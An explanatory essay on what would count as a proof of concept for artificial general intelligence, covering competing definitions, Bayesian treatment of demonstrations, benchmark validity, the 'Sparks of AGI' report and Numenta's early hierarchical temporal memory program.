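# What would count as a proof of concept for artificial general intelligence

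## What a claim to general intelligence asserts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and perform across roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Its opposite is a narrow system, built or tuned for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out that it could not apply its skill to any other kind of problem without substantial reprogramming. They make the same point about Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. Moving Watson to insurance or call-centre work would have taken new programming and people to score the relevant data. They compare this to operating on a person's brain before each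 new kind of task.

People who claim to have built AGI, or to know how to build it, usually offer a demonstration, in which a system does something that others can observe. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so people can compare results across systems. A proof of concept is a limited demonstration that a method can work, before a full system exists. Engineers in every field rely on them because few funders will pay for a full system on trust. In AI, though, people have used the same demonstration to argue for quite different conclusions.

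### Three claims about one short flight

Suppose a small workshop builds a powered aeroplane. On its first flight, it takes off from level ground, stays up for twelve seconds and lands intact.

The builders might claim to have a working aeroplane that a customer could buy and use. This is the finished-system claim. A twelve-second flight is little evidence for it, because a customer would want to see the aeroplane turn, carry a load, cope with wind, reach a useful destination, and do all of this again the next day with a different pilot.

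They might say, more modestly, that the machine is an aeroplane, though a poor one. The short flight is very good evidence for this early-version claim, provided that observers can rule out the alternatives. A glider launched from a hill can stay up just as long, so the exact number of seconds matters much less than the level ground, the engine and the pilot's control of the craft, which distinguish powered flight from a slow fall.

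Or they might say that wings, a light engine and a means of steering will, with more money and work, lead to machines that carry passengers across a sea. This is the method claim, and it concerns machines that nobody has built. The short flight supports it only a little, because a catapult can also put a person in the air for a few seconds, and building bigger catapults would never lead to a passenger service. The builders need a reason to expect their method to keep working as they scale it up, such as measurements of how lift grows with speed and wing area, or a second, larger craft that performs as they predicted from the first. A table of wind-tunnel measurements could easily support the method claim more than a twenty-second flight does.

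The claims can also fail separately. A prototype may crash because of one weak bolt even though the method is sound, and a machine may fly well enough even though its design can't be improved further.

In AI, the finished-system claim is that a particular machine, as it stands, has general intelligence. The early-version claim is that it has general intelligence in a weak or incomplete form. Microsoft researchers came close to this claim in 2023, when they declared that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 showed "sparks of AGI", as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recalls. The method claim is that some design or training procedure will lead to general intelligence if people develop it further. Adams and colleagues take the main difficulty with this claim from John Laird and Robert Wray, who listed requirements for a general system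 and warned that the builders of an architecture that meets some of them may be unable to extend it to the others without losing the ones it already meets.

*Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that the computer scientist Pei Wang has maintained since 2007, mentions several large companies that labelled their results "steps towards AGI" (Wang, 2007). In everyday language, a "step" could mean an early version of AGI or progress along a method that leads to it. Listeners who do not ask which is meant will tend to credit the speaker with both.

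The comparison with flight also makes success in AI seem easier to judge than it is. Anyone can see whether a machine is in the air, and the time and distance it flies are a fair measure of partial success. The researchers who first organised under the name AGI had no comparable test or measure.

### How the question arose

In about 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad capabilities, at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he thought this too controversial and asked friends for something better, and that Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". (Goertzel learned some years later that Mark Gubrud had used the term in 1997, in an article on future technology and its risks.)

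Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the name "artificial general intelligence" caught on among researchers who thought projects such as Deep Blue had drawn the field away from its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, considered the name pejorative because it divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. She notes that many of the supposedly limited goals, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance the field. According to Wang, around 40 researchers attended a first workshop in 2006, and the group began its own conferences in 2008 and journal in 2009.

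These researchers had some working prototypes, but most of their projects were at an early stage of engineering and some existed only as designs. They had few results that would convince a sceptic, and they said so openly. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), the book that had needed a title, describes its contents as "promising approaches to AGI, not successfully demonstrated ones". Its editors also admit that work on AGI had a bad reputation, as if it were like trying to build a perpetual motion machine.

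Earlier projects had given colleagues some grounds for that suspicion. The General Problem Solver took a goal and broke it into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each one. It solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and sums in which letters stand for digits. Goertzel and Pennachin object that these are not really general problems and that the program did no learning, but they think a mind probably needs something like its basic procedure. Solving the puzzles was therefore a fair proof of concept for one ingredient of a mind, but fell far short of demonstrating the general ability implied by the program's name.

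The AGI researchers Goertzel and Pennachin argued that success in specialised work counts for less than people suppose, because the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. Several AGI approaches had proved useful in specialised work. The argument was convenient for AGI researchers because mainstream AI had most of the good narrow results, but it also devalued the easiest evidence they could have produced for themselves.

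In *Artificial General Intelligence Research* (December 2004), Goertzel wrote in support of a fundraising drive for Novamente, the AGI system he and Pennachin were designing, and complained that their narrow-AI consulting paid for it far too slowly. A donor who responded was backing a claim about method, based on a design and an argument.

The AGI community could not agree on a test of partial progress, though one would have helped donors and colleagues. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, call this a recurrent difficulty of the field. They saw some fairly obvious candidates for a test of the final achievement, including the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a written conversation. Goertzel also wrote, in a survey for the field's journal, that a robot graduating from school or university would settle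 fairly simply whether human-level AGI had been achieved, but that measures of progress toward it remained controversial.

Adams and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a 2009 workshop, called the lack of a common framework for comparing results the greatest obstacle to progress. They found that the field lacked both a well-defined starting point and an agreed target. They also warned that a team that does not specify its tasks and environment carefully may produce a convincing demonstration that other researchers can hardly duplicate or compare with other work.

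The community therefore had passable tests for the finished-system claim, which its members were not making. Their funding and reputation depended on the early-version and method claims, but the community had no tests for those that everyone accepted.

### Why definitions differ, and what follows for a demonstration

Part of the trouble is still that researchers mean different things by AGI. According to Wang, this is because they all start from human intelligence but abstract from it at different levels. Some want to reproduce the structure of the brain, and some want to reproduce people's outward behaviour. Others aim at practical problem-solving, a collection of functions such as reasoning and perceiving, or general principles of rationality. Wang adds that the best way to reach one of these goals is usually a poor way to reach the rest. The most important choice for anyone judging a demonstration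 is between performance, learning ability and economic usefulness.

Under a performance definition, a system has general intelligence if it does enough different tasks well enough. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale with six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", that also separates narrow systems from general ones. The scale classifies systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. The researchers rated ChatGPT and some other language models of the time as already "emerging AGI", meaning at least equal to an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Scientific American notes that the proposal did not settle which tasks to use, how many a system must perform to count as general, or how to establish the human level for comparison. A later framework from the same company, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also requires both high capability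 and high generality, and uses human cognitive capabilities as the reference point.

A demonstration under this kind of definition has to be broad, so one brilliant result is not enough. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that level of ability and generality are separate dimensions. Musser's examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general.

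Definitions based on learning ability are closer to what the founders of the field had in mind. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition included the ability to learn to solve problems that a system did not know about when it was created. In another 2007 text, Wang and Goertzel wrote that AGI meant "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", not the ability to solve every kind of problem. Peter Voss, a contributor to the 2007 book, took a similar view in his essay *Essentials of general intelligence*, available from The Kurzweil Library. He wanted learning to be autonomous, cumulative and directed at varying and novel goals, and contrasted this with built-in specialities such as face recognition.

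If learning is the criterion, even a wide range of finished skills is weak evidence, because the skills alone do not show how the system acquired them. Observers also need to know what the system could do beforehand, what experience it then had, and how much it improved. A machine that fails every task on its first day might still qualify. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, applies a strict version of this standard to current models. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet, and should learn and reason better than people do after reading far less.

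OpenAI's charter gives the best-known economic definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, proposed something similar in 2005, writing that human-level AI would imply automating most of the tasks people do for pay. He recognized that engineers might in principle do this with a great many special-purpose systems, so he argued for a single educable system that could learn any of thousands of jobs. Under an economic definition, exam results are also a poor substitute for the work itself. Mitchell warns that a machine with a given score on a test designed for people may be unable to do what a person with that score can do.

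Anyone using one of these definitions must also decide whether physical work counts. Mitchell observes that common definitions dropped it once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Dropping physical work narrows the definition considerably, so many demonstrations look more complete than they would have in 2002.

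A language model might pass a bar examination, yet retain nothing from one case to the next and need a lawyer to check every brief. Under a performance definition of general intelligence, the examination is one useful result among the many its makers would need. Under a learning definition, the result is close to irrelevant, and the lack of retention counts heavily against the model. Under an economic definition, the claim depends on how much work the lawyer still has to do.

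Some scientists would drop the concept altogether. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence in people or machines, since different problems call for different abilities and some of these conflict. Goertzel agrees that no real intelligence is totally general, but writes that some are more general than others. That difference in degree seems enough to keep the concept useful, as long as nobody treats AGI as a line that a system either has or has not crossed. Wang concludes from the lack of consensus that statements such as "AGI has been achieved" are only personal opinions. That is fair when such a statement is made without explanation, but other people can check it if the speaker names a definition and says which of the three claims is at issue.

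### The question in its present form

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said that it marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Five days later, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6* (Revell, 2026) reported the view of Huang, whose company makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. Huang's words amount to a claim that a finished system exists. OpenAI's phrase is harder to classify, because an era can begin with an early version of AGI or only with a method that its owners trust to produce it.

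People without chips or models to sell also make such claims. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that four of the university's academics argued in the journal *Nature* that AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig said the same of much weaker models in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They predicted that people would one day recognise those models, for all their flaws, as the first true examples of AGI. Despite its title, the essay reads most naturally as an early-version claim. Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term, has been working with Astra and is less impressed. He told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

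These people could agree on every test result and still disagree about AGI, because they define it differently and make different claims about it. The question for 2026 is therefore which available demonstrations support which claims, and under which definition.

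## When a demonstration counts as evidence

A result is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If the ratio is 1, the result has no bearing on the claim, however impressive it looks. If the ratio is well above 1, the result is strong evidence for the claim, and if it is below 1, the result is evidence against it.

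This is why the level ground mattered so much for the workshop's aeroplane, since gliders almost never take off from it unaided.

Observers also need a starting point, because the same evidence should leave a believer and a sceptic in different places. Bayes' rule combines the starting point with the evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability of a claim with the probability of its opposite, so a probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19. In the odds form, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives it, one multiplies the odds before the result by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it:

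$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

Here G is the claim that a system is general, N is the claim that it is narrow, and E is the result. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

This example and its numbers are invented. Observers give a new system a 5% chance of being general before it has done anything in public. A general system would pass a certain test with probability 0.9. A narrow system would pass with probability 0.6 if its developers knew the task beforehand, because they could tune it for that task. It would pass with probability 0.05 if the task were held out, meaning that neither the system nor its developers saw it before the test.

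Suppose the system passes. If the developers knew the task, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. This raises the odds that the system is general from 1:19 to 1.5:19, and the probability from 5% to about 7%. If the task was held out, the pass might look identical on video, but the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.05, or 18. The odds then rise to 18:19, and the probability to about 49%.

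A second held-out pass, on an unrelated task, would bring the probability to about 94%. Equaling a single held-out pass would take about seven passes on known tasks, if those seven were independent. They probably aren't, because a system trained on one exam paper has often been trained on others too.

People who agree on the ratio can still disagree about the system if they started from different odds. After the first held-out pass, someone who started at odds of 1 to 999 would have a probability below 2%, while someone who started at even odds would have one of about 95%.

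In practice, nobody knows the probability that a narrow system would pass a given test, and people usually disagree about how high it is. Goertzel and Wigmore describe tests, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, that some researchers think only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others think a narrow system could. They see no way to find out except for many people to try hard, over a long time, to pass the tests by narrow methods. Those attempts would provide a measurement where researchers now rely on intuition.

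### Can success reveal the method behind it?

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, objects to inferring general intelligence from test results at all. The usual argument is that a system with general intelligence would pass a given test, this system passed, and therefore it has general intelligence. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because something else might also have produced the pass. Roitblat gives the example of missing cookies, which do not show who took them.

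One of Roitblat's examples is the first ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of puzzles in which pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule that the solver must apply to a new grid. He imagines a team that generates every pattern fitting the puzzles' constraints, pays people to label each one with its rule, and trains a model to report the labels. The model would pass even though people had done the reasoning.

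It is doubtful whether anyone could do this. A grid of 30 by 30 cells in ten colours has 10^900 possible states, and Roitblat only suggests that the constraints may leave a manageable number of patterns. But his general point does not depend on this scheme.

Passing a test does not prove generality, but evidence is rarely conclusive proof. A doctor who infers measles from a rash also reasons from an effect to one of its possible causes. The inference is reasonable if the other possible causes seldom produce that kind of rash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. For example, cookies that went missing this week count against a suspect who was abroad all week, even though they do not identify the thief.

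Roitblat goes too far when he writes that benchmarks are "of no value" for inferring the cause of a correct answer. That would be true only if the likelihood ratio were exactly 1. The ratio is close to 1 for tests on known tasks, and most of his complaints concern public benchmarks whose answers may be in the training data. Those complaints apply much less to held-out tasks. He also calls for careful experiments to test whether a competence is general, which would be pointless if success could never be evidence about the method.

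He also gives a good example of how such an experiment might work. A solver is asked whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. A computer could try every arrangement. A solver with more insight would notice that every domino covers one red and one black square, but the missing corners were the same colour, so the covering is impossible. Both methods give the same answer, but on a much larger board the first needs a new and far longer search, while the second gives its answer at once. Observers could therefore learn a good deal about a solver's method, without looking inside the solver, by changing the size of the board and timing the response.

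Some published experiments provide little evidence because almost any system would produce the same result. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) discusses the finding that language models have average personality scores like those of people. On a scale from 1 to 5, human averages in one sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66. A model that gives the same answer to every question also scores near the middle, because the questionnaire scores some questions in reverse. A model with no personality at all is therefore about as likely to match the human averages as a model that has one. Sühr and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted theories "subjected to grave danger" by their tests.

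### A machine with every answer stored

The best-known argument against judging intelligence by behaviour is a thought experiment in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) about a Turing test that lasts an hour. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, from a finite stock of words, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large team listing every conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. A simple machine stores the list. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line.

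This machine would pass the test, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. But he thinks that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own.

The obvious objection is that Block's machine would be too large to build. In his rough estimate, an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, each chosen from 10^15 meaningful ones, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers. Even an imaginary machine that had this capacity without being intelligent would refute that definition.

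That reply works against the definition but barely weakens the test as evidence. If Block's machine existed, it would pass every time, and nobody could distinguish it from a thinking machine by talking to it. But its prior probability is practically zero, because nobody can build it. When a real machine passes, observers can ignore this explanation and consider the feasible ones.

*Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) first calculates the chance that a machine would pass by luck. Suppose a machine would respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of remarks, and a judge tries 1,000 sequences drawn at random. The chance that the machine does well on more than three quarters of them is about 1 in 10^27. A score that high does not prove that a machine has a general capacity to converse, but the remaining doubt is too small to matter.

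Shieber then pointed out that the storage a table of answers needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Physicists estimate that the universe can hold about 10^120 bits. He allowed 10^200, but even a table of that size could cover only about 670 characters of English, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. His *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports a later calculation that cut the limit to a few seconds.

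These results rule out the complete table, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that there may be other, physically possible ways to simulate intelligence without having it. Block himself suggested a hybrid of a modest store of conversations and a bag of tricks. He had in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It looked for key words, so if a patient mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

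For a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, the main alternative to rule out is something like the hybrid, which could handle familiar material from memory and the rest with shortcuts. How often it would pass depends on the test. The Encyclopedia's entry argues that success in many long sessions against a variety of skilled judges is far stronger evidence than one short success against beginners. Over several hours, a judge trying to expose tricks would probably catch ones that a person looking for help would miss in five minutes.

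### Why tests made for people lose their validity

The intelligence tests that psychologists have refined for over a century are an alternative to conversation, but a good score is weaker evidence of general ability in a program than in a person. Members of an email list on AGI argued about such tests after Goertzel and Wigmore published their essay in 2011. Tim Tyler thought that how to test intelligence was already a solved problem. Goertzel replied, "Absolutely not". Among people, skill at verbal analogies goes with many other useful abilities, but narrow programs at the time could already solve such analogies reasonably well and had no other useful abilities.

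Psychologists judge a test by its reliability, meaning that its scores are consistent and precise, and its validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that they establish both by giving the test to a representative sample of the people it is meant for. The validity of an IQ test therefore depends partly on the population that takes it.

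Roitblat shows how this worked with the first intelligence tests. The Paris schools had asked Alfred Binet to find children who needed extra help. He could not observe intelligence directly, so he looked for things that were easy to score and tended to accompany it. Vocabulary later became one such measure. It works reasonably well for children who grew up speaking the language of the test, but giving an English vocabulary test to a child raised in Spanish would be absurd. A language model's vocabulary is determined by its designers. Practice also distorts scores. Roitblat cites the College Board's figure that 20 hours of practice raises a score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, by 115 points, and a model may train on more practice material than any student could memorise in that time.

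Hardly anyone is brilliant at analogies and helpless at everything else, so a tester can safely neglect that possibility when testing a person. Among machines, that combination was normal in 2011. A high score on an analogy test therefore has a much lower likelihood ratio as evidence of general intelligence when a machine earns it than when a person does.

Sühr and colleagues state that a test must have what statisticians call measurement invariance before anyone compares its scores across groups. This means that test-takers with the same level of the trait should have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Researchers can check this by seeing whether each question relates to the trait in the same way for people and for models. If it doesn't, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in the two groups. Sühr and colleagues cite Jung and colleagues,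 who found that questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality did not carry over to language models, because the models' scores did not correspond to their behaviour in related tasks.

The argument also applies to machines' low scores. Sühr and colleagues remark that if a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm showed zero, nobody would conclude that the robot was dead.

A machine's exam result is still some evidence of ability, but passing a chemistry exam doesn't by itself show that the machine can do a chemist's work. With thousands of models now available, researchers could test this directly by checking whether the models that do best on the exam also do best at daily laboratory work.

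### What AI benchmarks measure

Many tests designed for machines have the same weakness. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed language model benchmarks in papers from six leading conferences. They narrowed 46,114 articles published up to 2024 down to 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark, and had 29 specialists examine them for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the ability in question.

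About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured it. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real difference between two models from chance. (These percentages are themselves approximate. When second reviewers coded 46 of the papers again, the agreement was only moderate.)

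The choice of questions can mislead even when every answer is correct. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because it forbids calculators, its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. An average score also depends on how many questions each subject has. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that is good at law will therefore score higher than one that is good at chemistry, and nobody has given a reason why law should be the better sign of general intelligence.

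Sühr and colleagues trace a shift toward bolder descriptions of benchmarks. The makers of early benchmarks called them datasets for measuring accuracy on a task, while newer benchmarks are presented, by their makers or by others, as measures of general intelligence or reasoning. In at least one case, researchers also described older benchmarks this way, although the people who built them had not.

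### The unicorn in "Sparks of AGI"

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report of more than 150 pages on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and still incomplete form of AGI.

Most of the evidence in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" consisted of examples. The researchers asked GPT-4 to prove in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They also asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams with typed commands. Although this version of GPT-4 could handle only text, its commands produced a crude but recognisable unicorn. The researchers then removed the horn from an altered version of the code and asked the model to put it back, which it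 did in roughly the right place.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" sensibly tested GPT-4 on new tasks created for the study, because any existing benchmark might have been in the model's training data. The paper also acknowledged that this approach was subjective and informal.

The examples differ a good deal in value. Proofs about prime numbers fill textbooks, so the poem mostly tested whether the model could recast familiar material in verse. The unicorn is better, since far fewer people draw animals in TikZ.​ 

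The missing horn is the strongest of the three, because a system that had only stored a drawing would have had no answer stored for the altered code. This test works the same way as the larger checkerboard.

Readers could not estimate how often a less general system would have done the same. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the model's architecture or training data, and that the paper's core claim therefore "literally cannot be tested with serious scrutiny". He compared the researchers to a crank who wants scientific credit for an idea but will show only its output. Outsiders also had difficulty repeating the work, because they never had the early version and OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it.

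Outsiders could test the GPT-4 that OpenAI released by giving it new tasks, just as people judge one another's abilities without knowing what is inside anyone's head, so Marcus's "cannot be tested" is a little too strong. But secrecy about the training data makes it hard to know which tasks are new. In the invented example, if there is a one-in-ten chance that a supposedly held-out task had leaked, a narrow system's chance of passing rises from 0.05 to 0.105. A pass then raises observers' confidence that the system is general to 31% instead of 49%.

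"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" uses a definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by a group of psychologists, which includes learning quickly and learning from experience. GPT-4 did not keep learning after its training ended, as the researchers acknowledged. Their examples were evidence of breadth, and would count for more under a definition based on performance than under the one they chose.

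Companies have since built much more capable language models. This is good evidence for the method claim that the general approach had further to go, a claim the unicorn did little to support. But this progress does not settle whether the 2023 model already had a weak form of general intelligence, which Bean and colleagues still listed as an open dispute in 2025.

### The controls a demonstration needs

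A good control makes it harder for a narrow system to pass, or at least lets observers estimate how easily one could. The table extends the invented example to some common defects. In every row, observers start with a probability of 5% and see the system pass once.

| How the pass came about | Chance for a narrow system | Chance for a general system | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
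| Held-out task, one attempt | 0.05 | 0.9 | 18 | 49% |
| Same, with one chance in ten of a leak | 0.105 | 0.9 | 8.6 | 31% |
| One success shown from 20 held-out tasks | 0.64 | almost 1 | 1.6 | 8% |
| Task known beforehand | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 7% |

Held-out tasks do the most to make a demonstration count as evidence. They need to be new in kind, since developers who know the type of task can prepare for it without seeing the exact questions. Goertzel proposed, in the discussion below his essay, giving several systems a collection of unannounced, qualitatively different tasks and watching them learn. Benchmark makers often do something much easier and reuse data from existing benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found such reuse in about 43% of the benchmarks they reviewed. It increases the risk that the questions appeared in models' training data.

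The third row shows why developers should report all their attempts. A narrow system that passes one held-out task in twenty has a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty tries. If its developers publish only that success, readers will think the first row applies, even if everything published is accurate.

Researchers have to set the criteria for success before they see the result. Turing gave a fairly exact criterion in 1950, when he predicted machines that would leave an average interrogator with no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. A looser criterion can fit almost any outcome. For example, Sühr and colleagues observe that when a model's personality scores differ from the human average, someone can always say that it has a different personality.

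Human help is easier to overlook. Block describes a man who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Roitblat discusses a study by Goh and colleagues that compared a language model's diagnoses with those of physicians, some of whom could use the model. The model did well on its own, but the researchers had spent considerable time refining its instructions, while the physicians wrote theirs in minutes. He concludes that the study in effect compared two sets of instructions. The designers of a harness, the software that feeds a model inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions, may likewise have built part of the solution into it.

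Developers should also disclose how much money and computing time a demonstration took. With enough computing power, a program can solve the mutilated checkerboard by trying every arrangement. Its answer will look as good as anyone's, but the resources it used would reveal the method.

Controls can also be so strict that a general system fails for irrelevant reasons. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required answers in a structured format, which some models have trouble producing. The reviewers recommend testing that skill separately and allowing retries. The likelihood ratio depends on how likely a general system is to pass, as well as how likely a narrow one is. Goertzel and Wigmore suspect that a partly built general system does worse at a task than a simple program made for it. If so, a pass may count against generality.

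Finally, other people have to repeat the demonstration with their own questions. Shieber's calculation assumed a judge who chose the questions at random, and it convinces only that judge. Anyone else has to trust that the judge and the machine's builders did not agree on the questions beforehand. Shieber notes that researchers in his field already called a demonstration with prearranged questions a "cooked demo".

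## Object recognition from line drawings as a proof of concept

Around 2004 Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George wrote a program that recognised simple line drawings, and they put its code online with all their training and test pictures. Anyone who suspected them of choosing test pictures to suit the program could download it and try other drawings.

Hawkins had founded two makers of handheld computers, Palm Computing and Handspring, before he turned to brain research. George was an electrical engineer at Stanford. They presented the program as a first result of a theory of the whole neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which handles much of seeing, speaking and planning. In 2005 they founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky to turn the theory into software. When the company released its first tools in 2007, UnreasonableMan wrote on the news site Slashdot that the goal was a model of the human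 brain that could recognise faces and drive (*Jeff Hawkins' Cortex Sim Platform Available*).

Hawkins and George (2007), in *Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, wrote that their technology offered the promise of machines that match or exceed people at many cognitive tasks. That November, Hawkins gave a talk on how the theory might lead to "truly intelligent machines", announced in Purdue University's *Philip F. Bagwell Lecture* (2007). This is an ambitious method claim for software that recognized line drawings of things such as cats and ladders.

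### How the software learned to group shifted images

When a vertical bar one pixel wide moves one pixel to the right, it looks much the same to a person, but a program that compares pixels finds no black pixels in common between the old bar and the new one. One remedy is to store a standard picture of each object, then shift, resize and rotate each new image until it fits. Hawkins and George accept that this works for printed letters, but point out that no regular transformation turns the back of a dog into its head.

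Their alternative, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), relies on time. Two patterns that appear one right after the other probably come from the same object, as when a person's eyes move across an apple. HTM therefore learns from films of moving drawings. *Pattern Recognition by Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (Maltoni, 2011), an independent study from the University of Bologna, calls this "time as supervisor" because the order of the frames replaces a person labeling pictures.

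An HTM is a pyramid of small units called nodes. *A respectful critique of the Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM) concept*, a blog post from April 2007, explains how a node at the bottom learned in Numenta's released software. The node received a patch of 4 by 4 pixels and recorded every distinct pattern that appeared there as the drawings slid past and changed size. Only about 150 of the 65,536 possible black-and-white patterns appeared, because the drawings had only clean horizontal and vertical lines.

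The node is then shown more film and fills in a table with 150 rows and 150 columns. Whenever one pattern directly follows another, it adds 1 to the cell where they meet. Finally, it divides the patterns into groups by starting with the pattern that has the most connections, following the strong links to other patterns, and setting these aside as one group. It then repeats this with the remaining patterns. Vertical bars in different positions end up in the same group because they often followed one another in the film. One node that Maltoni trained had 133 patterns in 14 groups, including one for horizontal bars, one for vertical bars and four for different kinds of corner.

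To recognise a new patch, the node compares it with each stored pattern and adds up the results for each group:

$$y_i = e^{-\lVert c_i-\lambda\rVert^2/\sigma^2}, \qquad s_j=\sum_i P(c_i\mid g_j)\,y_i$$

Here λ is the new patch, c_i is a stored pattern, and y_i is their similarity, which falls off faster when σ is smaller. P(c_i | g_j) is how often that pattern occurs within group j, and s_j is the group's score.

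A hypothetical node has stored only the four possible vertical bars and the four horizontal ones, with the bars in each group equally common and σ equal to 1. Its input is a vertical bar with the bottom pixel missing, which differs by one pixel from the nearest vertical bar and by at least five from any horizontal bar. The vertical group scores 0.093 and the horizontal group 0.005. Both scores would be the same if the damaged bar were in any other column.

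A node on the next level receives these scores instead of pixels and stores common combinations of groups. In Maltoni's notation, [5, 3, 1, 1] means group 5 in one patch, group 3 in the next and group 1 in the last two. A drawing can therefore shift or bend a little without changing what the upper levels receive. This also saves memory, because a dog, a cat and a car can share the same stored edge.

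### Ninety-one objects, two drawings of each

The original program, described by George and Hawkins in *Invariant Pattern Recognition using Bayesian Inference on Hierarchical Sequences*, was simpler than this. It had three levels and worked on black-and-white pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The bottom level assigned each patch of the picture to one of 13 groups. Each region on the middle level combined the results from 16 patches, so it received 208 yes-or-no values. During training, the researchers gave the middle level a label for the object on the screen. The top level then counted the votes of 16 middle regions.

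They trained the program on 91 objects, with two drawings of each in simulated motion. It then recognised all the training drawings. For new drawings, they let it make up to 12 small "eye movements", on the theory that the right answer would stay the same from one glance to the next while wrong answers would vary. It recognised drawings, some made by colleagues with a computer mouse, that differed from the training pair in position, size and shape.

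The perfect score on the training drawings means little, since a program that had only stored them would get it too. The colleagues' drawings are much better evidence. A hand-drawn figure is never an exact shifted copy of a stored one, so the program had to tolerate distortions that nobody had specified. But George and Hawkins published only examples of its successes and failures on new drawings, and didn't report how often it succeeded or how a simpler program scored on them. Guessing would be right once in 91 tries. A program that centred and resized each drawing and then picked the nearest stored one would surely do better than that, and readers could not tell how much better HTM did than such a program.

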